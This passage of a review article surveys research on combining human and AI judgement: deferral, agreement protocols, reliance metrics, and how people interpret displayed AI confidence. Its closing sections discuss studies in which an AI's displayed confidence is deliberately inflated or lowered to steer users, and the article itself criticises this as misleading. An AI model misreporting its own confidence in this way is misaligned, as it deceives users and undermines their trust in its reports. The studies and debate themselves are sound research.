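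The researchers tested this on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for thresholds had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately, except on the census task, where the chance of a high income did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Alignment was imperfect, but thresholds require only that the chance of the outcome rise with the AI's confidence at each level of human confidence, which is a weaker condition than full alignment.

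These learners were algorithms, so the experiment does not show that people would learn faster. The result also depends on the learner getting feedback whatever it decides. A doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive will still see them, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

### Knowing where the errors overlap

The no-free-lunch theorem applies when nobody knows how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the truth. Peng and colleagues identify two ways around it. The parties' errors can be independent, as in the classic argument for majority voting, or someone can learn this relationship from past data. Independence is hard to guarantee for a person and a model, so learning from data is more promising.

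Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a person can do with only part of that data. Their decision-maker predicts a number and knows how accurate their own predictions are and how those predictions relate to the model's, but not how closely the model's predictions follow the truth. This is realistic for a scientist, who can easily ask a model to forecast a thousand experiments but can run only a few.

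Let $\theta$ be the true value and $\phi_H$ the person's prediction. Let $\delta$ be the lowest covariance between the model's prediction and the truth that the person considers possible, and $\gamma$ the highest covariance between the two parties' errors. In the basic version of the model, with normally distributed errors, the person can use the model's prediction in a way that is certain to improve on their own, on average, if and only if

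$$\gamma < \delta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\phi_H \mid \theta)}{\text{Var}(\phi_H)}$$

The fraction is the share of the variation in the person's predictions that is error. If the person tends to be too high when the model is too low, $\gamma$ is negative, and any positive link between the model and the truth is enough. If their errors overlap, the model has to be better or the person worse. When error makes up 36% of the variation in the person's predictions, $\gamma$ must be less than 0.36 times $\delta$. Someone who knew the model's accuracy exactly would not need to meet this condition and could gain from any new information in the model's predictions.

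The safe method removes from the model's prediction whatever the person's prediction already implies, then moves the person's prediction slightly in the direction of what is left.

Byun and Wilder compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-5 models with human forecasts. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the models' errors and the human errors had a correlation of 0.96, and the safe method did not measurably improve on recalibrated human forecasts. On the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and the method reduced mean squared error by about 3%. Telling the model to reason as a contrarian lowered the correlation to 0.50 on ForecastBench and to −0.34 on the experiments, where the method then reduced mean squared error by about 6%. No other prompt produced a negative correlation. Newer models may make different errors, but higher accuracy alone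 would not ensure that their errors differ from people's.

### Learning when to defer

Another use of past data is to decide who should handle each case. In learning to defer, a system is trained on cases that include the features, the person's answer, the model's answer and the truth. It passes a new case to the person when

$$\Pr(\text{person correct} \mid x) > \Pr(\text{model correct} \mid x)$$

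Suppose a model is right on 90% of common diseases and 60% of rare ones, while a doctor is right on 80% of both. If 80 of 100 patients have common diseases, the model alone gets 84 right and the doctor alone gets 80. Sending the patients with rare diseases to the doctor and the rest to the model gets 88 right. This assumes the system can recognise which patients are likely to have rare diseases. It also uses only one judgement per case, ignoring any information the other could add.

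People's reliability also changes, for example when they get tired. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, point out that most earlier work treats it as fixed. If the doctor's accuracy falls to 50% late in a shift, the system in the example gets 82 patients right, which is worse than the model alone. Their method uses the expert's recent results to predict current reliability. In tests on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech, it adapted better than earlier methods, but it needs prompt feedback on whether the expert's recent decisions were right.

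### Exchanging estimates until both agree

The model and the person can also take turns giving probabilities, as in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024). The model goes first, and each revises their estimate in response to the other's until the two are within some distance $\varepsilon$. The main requirement is conversation calibration, which means that each party's estimate must match the observed frequency across all cases where they gave that estimate right after the other party gave a particular one. In the example with 100 questions, a person who would have said 40% and then heard the model say 80% should reply "0%", because the answer is never yes in those cases.

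Conversation calibration forces the parties towards agreement. Suppose one party replies to an estimate $p$ with a new estimate $q$. Since $q$ is calibrated for that pair of estimates, the average squared error falls by exactly

$$(p-q)^2$$

If they still disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in at least a share $\delta$ of cases, each round lowers the overall error by at least $\varepsilon^2\delta$. The error cannot fall below zero, so this can continue for at most

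$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta}$$

rounds. Every extra round of disagreement therefore makes the final estimate more accurate.

The bound is loose for practical purposes, since agreement to within 10 points in 90% of cases could take up to 1,000 rounds. If the parties exchange only the actions they recommend, and stop when each considers the other's action nearly as good as their own, the limit is $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds with the same values. Collina and colleagues also give an algorithm that makes any model approximately conversation-calibrated. Nothing comparable can do this for a person, but the condition is much less demanding than those in Robert Aumann's classic 1976 result, which applies to perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs.

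Two parties can agree without having pooled what they know. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a separate coin toss, and the question is whether the two results differ. Each says 50%, so they agree immediately, although together they know the answer. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that excludes such cases. The condition is that whenever some rule using both parties' information beats a constant guess, a rule using only one party's information also beats it, if only slightly. When this holds, the parties' conversation can do at least as well as the best joint rule in a chosen class, such as all linear rules of limited size. The coin tosses fail the condition because neither result alone helps predict whether the two differ.

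### Measuring reliance against a rational benchmark

All these methods still leave the question of how well people use the advice they get. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, avoid judging decisions in hindsight by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. They then compare four scores:

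- The baseline, $R_0$, is the better of always following the AI and always following the person's own answer.
- The benchmark, $R$, is the score of a rational decision-maker who chooses between the two recommendations case by case.
- The constrained benchmark, $R_m$, is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the person did.
- The actual score is $B$.

The gap between benchmark and actual score then splits into two parts:

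$$\underbrace{\frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0}}_{\text{reliance loss}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{\frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}}_{\text{discrimination loss}}$$

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases, so it depends on how well the person separates good advice from bad, not on how well the model's confidence does.

Suppose a person and an AI give different answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of 60 questions of one kind and 30% of 40 questions of another. Always following the AI scores 60, and following it only on the first kind scores 76. Someone who follows it on 50 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second scores 62 on average, which is 2 points better than always following it and 14 points short of 76. The best possible score for following the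 AI 70 times is 72, so this person loses 10 points by choosing the wrong cases and 4 by following the AI too often, and advice to "trust the AI less" would address only those 4.

Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues on questions from a law school admission test. People followed the AI too often, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this over-reliance was why explanations did not help. But reliance loss was very small, and most of the loss came from accepting the wrong recommendations. In a study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational benchmark barely exceeded the baseline, so the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit from combining human and AI judgement, however well people behaved.

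The framework requires a record of what people would have answered alone. It also cannot show whether a person who follows bad advice has overrated the AI or underrated themselves. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the observed results in advance, which makes the benchmark too high when every case is different. A more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

### From yes-or-no questions to free text

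The no-free-lunch theorem and the results on human-aligned confidence assume yes-or-no outcomes. Guo and colleagues' framework allows more than two possible answers, but the person must choose between their own answer and the AI's. Byun and Wilder's main results are about numerical predictions, and agreement protocols can handle probabilities for many outcomes.

Prediction sets partly extend this approach to questions with a list of possible answers. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), a person proposes a set of answers and the AI revises it, using one threshold for answers the person proposed and another for the rest. The aim is to keep the correct answer if the person included it and add it if they missed it. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) extends this to repeated exchanges. People then change their proposals in response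 to the AI, so thresholds set on past data become unreliable.

The yes-or-no results apply to free text if the only question is whether the model's answer is correct and the person either accepts or rejects it. The person's confidence must refer to that same answer. If a model is 70% confident in "Canberra" and a user is 60% confident in "Sydney", higher confidence from the user means the model's answer is less likely to be right, so alignment between the two numbers has no clear meaning. The user would instead have to read "Canberra" and give a probability for it before seeing the model's 70%.

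Even this would leave out much of what people do with text. Someone given a draft report may keep two paragraphs, correct a date and rewrite the conclusion. The final version is neither the model's recommendation nor the person's own, so the reliance level is undefined. A benchmark would also need a utility for every version the person might have written.

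## How people read and use displayed uncertainty

To combine a model's confidence with their own judgement, people have to notice it, interpret it and decide how much weight to give it. Chatbots seldom display a probability, so users usually have to infer one from the wording of the answer. Some experiments use generative models, whose users read text, while others use classifiers that show a percentage beside each choice. Researchers can control the percentage exactly, but results from classifiers may not carry over to chatbots.

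### What users infer from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of language models' confidence reaches their users. They took each model's confidence from its token probabilities for multiple-choice questions, and from its true-or-false judgement of its own answer for trivia questions. They then showed 122 people the answers with the models' default explanations, but without the confidence numbers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The table gives the AUROC of the models' confidence and of people's estimates.

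| Model | Questions | Model's confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, while readers did only slightly better than chance. Readers were also overconfident in the multiple-choice answers, perhaps partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. The questions covered the whole range of model confidence, so the two models were right only 50% to 55% of the time, and anyone who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. Knowing the subject made little difference. With GPT-3.5, readers who expected to score above 50% on a topic had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.289, against 0.292 for the rest.

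In a second experiment, the researchers showed 179 other people explanations worded as "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with long reasons, short reasons or none. Both the wording and the length strongly affected readers' estimates. People trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (median 115 words) more than its short ones (median 34 words), but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

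Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used two cut-offs to divide confidence into low, medium and high, and kept only the responses that said "not sure" at low confidence, "somewhat sure" at medium and "sure" at high. For all three models, readers' estimates had better calibration and discrimination in this subset than with the default explanations. This was a simulation, since nobody in the experiment saw a model whose wording consistently followed its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the wording more, or stop noticing it.

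Better estimates did not lead to better answers. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence left their accuracy unchanged, because someone who knows no physics cannot replace a doubtful physics answer with a better one. A warning would be most useful when people can abstain or look the answer up, but participants could do neither. In the +1/−9/0 case, a person who abstains because of a warning about an answer with a 60% chance of being right avoids an average loss of 3 points, even without knowing the right answer.

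### What "85% confident" means to its readers

People disagree about what a displayed confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a medical answer with a confidence label. Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer. Several switched between meanings during a single interview.

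Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but the readings lead to different behaviour. Someone who reads 85% as the probability that an answer is correct should expect about one in seven such answers to be wrong, while someone who reads it as a sign that the answer has been checked has no reason to check it again.

In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, Warren and colleagues found that 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. Yet asking a chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways to verify an answer. People more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

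The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a mock screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer covered snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either correct or deliberately wrong. Some screenshots included a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence expressing confidence or doubt. Others had only source icons or nothing extra. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

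Answers with high displayed confidence averaged 3.77 and those with low confidence 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made the same small difference. The effect of confidence did not vary significantly with the format, so a fall from 85% to 30%, which would reverse many decisions, apparently lowered the average by only a fraction of a point. The interviewees had mostly preferred percentages, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust and simple labels the highest.

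Once participants learned whether the answer was right, trust no longer differed between the types of indicator. This is weak evidence against the indicators, since a probability has little further use once the result is known. A more serious limitation is that each participant saw only one screenshot and made no decision, so participants could not learn whether high confidence tended to go with correct answers.

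Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not change people's confidence in their decisions much. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were slightly more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low (about 5.9 versus 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7). Their confidence was much the same whether the AI explained its uncertainty, its verdict or nothing.

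If a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold, the answers it gives deserve more trust. But in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants did not infer that an AI that sometimes refused was more confident in its definite answers. Developers may have to tell users about the threshold for it to affect their trust.

### From a number to an action

Even people who understand a probability may not act on it as decision theory assumes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two classifiers, one for rain and one for loan repayment. In the rain experiment, 150 people imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a probability of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. In the loan experiment, 175 people acted as bank officers, rated how likely they were to approve a loan, and could revise the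 rating after seeing the predicted chance of repayment. Each person saw 20 cases and learned the outcome of each.

Some participants saw the raw predictions and others saw calibrated ones. Calibration lowered the ECE from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans. Other participants saw predictions with a further correction from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people decide under risk. According to this theory, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. A probability $p$ has the effect of

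$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.71$, a value from a survey of Americans, which gives 90% the effect of 79% and 10% the effect of 17%. The correction reverses the formula, so it displays 90% when the intended effect is 79%.

Calibration alone hardly changed the correlation between the predictions and people's ratings. Calibration followed by the correction raised it significantly in both experiments. For loans, however, this was not significantly better than applying the correction to the raw predictions, so calibration may have contributed little there. The raw errors averaged only six to nine percentage points, which is hard to notice over 20 cases.

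Participants' reported trust did not differ significantly between the real versions of the model, including those that changed what people did. A developer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed those changes. A higher correlation between people's ratings and the probability of rain does not prove that they made better decisions. For example, someone who should cancel whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% should give only ratings of 1 and 5, which would not rise steadily with the probability. Nizri and colleagues compared trust and correlation between the versions, but not payoffs.

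### Fluent answers and friendly chatbots

People judge an answer by its style as well as by any confidence label. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State press release, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, published in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*. In the experiment, 477 people asked an AI health assistant a question, and it replied with false information, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the information more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

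Liao and Sundar also gave some participants a warning icon, a verification button they had to press, or one they could choose to press. The icon alone did not reduce trust, but trust fell among people who pressed a button. Nearly half of those with a choice pressed it, but they may have been more sceptical from the start, so the compulsory button is a fairer test. The press release reports no effect sizes, which makes the effects of style and a confidence label hard to compare.

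An AI can also make people more confident without displaying any confidence. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in written text, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it.

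Another of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale up to 100. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Money at stake | AI available | Questions declined | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 17% | 30 | 28% |
| No | Yes | 1% | 76 | 10% |
| Yes | No | 21% | 38 | 33% |
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 74 | 17% |

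When the gain and the loss are equal, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. Participants with AI and money at stake were right 17% of the time and declined almost no questions, so they lost about 6 cents per question, when declining every question would have cost them nothing. Having money at stake made people consult the AI a little less often, 4.9 times in six questions instead of 5.4. In a later experiment, reminding them of the stakes before every question raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% declined by people without AI. The pattern was similar when the advice appeared automatically.

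Sensible delegation could explain this behaviour, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it cannot, because the advice was wrong. Whether delegation is sensible depends on what people know when they delegate. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on films has a reason to accept an answer about one, and GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly. The experiments do show that a plausible answer can remove people's doubt when they have little knowledge to judge it by, so a model that answers when it should abstain also makes its users less likely to abstain.

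AI advice can instead lower the confidence of people who have already made up their minds. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a 440-person experiment published in *Decision Support Systems*. Participants received a recommendation, labelled as AI, that disagreed with their own judgement. Their confidence fell, and it fell more among those who rejected the advice. The two results are compatible if an AI's answer raises confidence when people have no view of their own and lowers it when it contradicts a view they already hold.

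### Trust after a confident error

Warren and colleagues' interviewees considered a wrong answer with high confidence much worse than a right answer with low confidence. One said such an error would make them "very mad" and that they would probably stop using AI. The large experiment measured this reaction by asking about trust before and after people learned whether the answer was correct. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 points if it was wrong.

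Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. The larger fall could occur without a special penalty for overconfidence, if the high-confidence label raised trust somewhat at first and everyone ended up at about the same level once they knew the truth. Confidence and correctness also interacted, which would fit an extra penalty for confident errors, but the interaction explained only about 0.1% of the variation.

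People reacted this way after being told explicitly whether the chatbot was right or wrong. In ordinary use, many errors go unnoticed, so trust may have no reason to fall. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an AI that made mistakes became less accurate but more confident, even after errors. In Nizri's experiments, people did see every outcome, but their trust after 20 cases did not differ significantly from their trust at the start. Rain after a forecast of 20% is weak evidence against the forecaster, so stable trust may be reasonable there. A wrong drug dose that a chatbot labelled "high confidence" seems to be stronger evidence against the chatbot.

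Even a calibrated model is wrong on about 5% of the answers it labels "95% confident". A user who reads the label as a guarantee will lose trust after the first error, while one who reads it as a probability would conclude that the label is inaccurate only after seeing many more errors than expected.

### How an AI's confidence changes a person's own

Methods that combine human and model confidence usually treat the person's confidence as a fixed source of information. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence shifts towards the AI's. They asked 270 people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to state their confidence in each judgement. Participants judged 40 cases alone, 40 with a classifier and then another 40 alone. The classifier was right on 80% of its cases, with an average confidence of 80%,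 so it was nearly calibrated overall.

During the middle stage, the gap between people's average confidence and the AI's narrowed, even though people stated their confidence in each case before seeing the AI's. Part of this change persisted after the AI was removed. The remaining change was significant among people who received no feedback on their answers, but not among those who received feedback after every case. It made no significant difference whether the AI advised the person, shared the decision or made the decision while the person watched.

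For most participants, the shift made calibration worse. Participants were right about 64% of the time on their own. Of the 270, 201 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards 80% took them further from their actual accuracy. Confidence also became less informative about who was good at the task. The correlation between a participant's average confidence and accuracy was 0.17 in the first stage, 0.06 in the second and 0.03 in the third. In the groups where the AI advised or shared the decision, worse calibration was associated with less accurate final decisions.

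This matters for the recalibration methods that produce human-aligned confidence, because they use records of how often people were right at each level of confidence. If working with the AI changes what a person means by "80% sure", those records go out of date. However, every participant saw an AI with the same average confidence, so the experiment cannot show how people would respond to a less confident one.

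*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) provides that comparison. In a preregistered experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that a picture showed an immature white blood cell, which can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw the prediction of an image classifier that was about 94% accurate. Finally, they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI. The classifier's predictions took one of three forms, with 100 people in each group:

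- its original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model;
- recalibrated probabilities, more than 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%;
- a plain label without a probability.

Only the underconfident display improved people's later calibration. Among participants who saw it, the calibration-error part of the Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other two groups hardly changed. According to the average fitted curve, when these participants gave a 95% probability, they were right roughly 70% of the time before seeing the AI and more than 80% of the time afterwards.

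People who saw the cautious display became less certain in general, which helped because they had been far too certain at the start. Participants did not learn which cells were difficult, and the cautious display gave no clear extra benefit in discrimination. Accuracy rose by about three or four percentage points in all three groups. The recalibrated display described the classifier accurately, but it showed overconfident novices a level of certainty that only a judge with 94% accuracy could justify. The test came in the same session, so how long the improvement lasts is unknown.

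### Should a display be adjusted for its reader?

If people underweight high probabilities, or learn more from a cautious AI, a designer might deliberately display a number that differs from the best estimate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) make the best-known case for this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. Their participants dated paintings, recognised cities, detected sarcasm or guessed incomes, then saw advice and could change their answers. The "AI" advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants, which was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated.

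People were right 64% to 73% of the time before the advice, depending on the task, and 74% to 77% afterwards. They would have done better still by always following it. The researchers trained small neural networks on these responses to predict how a person would react to a given level of confidence, then looked for the display that would produce the most accurate final answers. If $c$ is the adviser's confidence in its recommendation (50% or more) and $g$ is the number on the screen,

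$$\ln\frac{g}{1-g} = \alpha \ln\frac{c}{1-c} + \beta$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the displayed confidence is unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, 60% becomes 80% and 80% becomes 92%. The recommendation and the order of the confidences stay the same, but the advice looks more certain. In tests with new participants, exaggerated confidence improved the accuracy of people's final answers and their confidence in them.

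This is probably because the adviser was better than most participants, who gave its advice too little weight. Exaggeration would do harm if people already gave the advice too much weight, as they did with the wrong answers about films. It did do harm in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with *As Confidence Aligns*. In the experiment, 126 people identified cities from photographs with the help of an AI that was right 70% of the time, and the researchers varied its average displayed confidence.

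| Average confidence shown | People who noticed it was wrong | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% | 26% | 7.2 points |

People who saw the overconfident display followed more wrong advice, and people who saw the underconfident one rejected more correct advice. The adjustment was cruder than Vodrahalli's, which was chosen using a model of human behaviour to improve the result. The two studies suggest that an adjustment has to fit how a particular group of people responds to a particular adviser, and that misjudging that response can remove much of the advice's benefit.

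The main objection to adjusted displays is that they misreport the model's confidence. Vodrahalli and colleagues concede that their method can mislead users and do not recommend it for practical use. Adjustment also poses a practical problem because readers differ. In the +1/−9/0 case, acting is worthwhile only above 90%. A person who underweights high probabilities as the prospect-theory formula describes treats a calibrated 95% as 86%, so they abstain and give up an expected half point. If the correction raises the displayed figure to 99%, they treat it as about 95% and act.

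The same correction harms someone who takes numbers literally. An answer with a 79% chance of being right appears as 90%, and one with an 80% chance appears as about 91%. The literal reader acts on the second answer and loses a full point on average. People who read the display correctly therefore lose the guarantee of no swap regret. The correction also gives a company that profits when people use its product a respectable reason to exaggerate how reliable its answers are.

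Telling users about the adjustment would answer part of the ethical objection, but it may weaken the effect. In a second experiment, with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and gave them feedback on their practice answers. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem. But they also lost trust in its predictions and still rejected too much correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. People might react differently if they were told that a designer had lowered the numbers to help them learn, rather than that the AI was faulty, but none of these experiments tested that.

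The purposes of adjusting a display can also conflict. Vodrahalli's participants made better decisions with a more confident AI, while the novices in the blood-cell experiment learned more from a less confident one. A hospital that wants accurate diagnoses now and well-calibrated trainees later could not achieve both with one altered number. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* rejects covert misreporting and proposes keeping the model's calibrated probability available alongside a separate, openly labelled teaching signal.

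For ordinary use, the evidence favours changing how the probability is displayed before changing the probability itself. Wording that matches the model's confidence, as in Steyvers's simulation, misstates nothing and gives readers a cue they already respond to. Where the stakes are known, software can also compare the calibrated number with the user's threshold and recommend acting, checking or abstaining. That would spare the user the step where Nizri's participants seem to have gone wrong, but whether people would follow the recommendation still needs to be tested.
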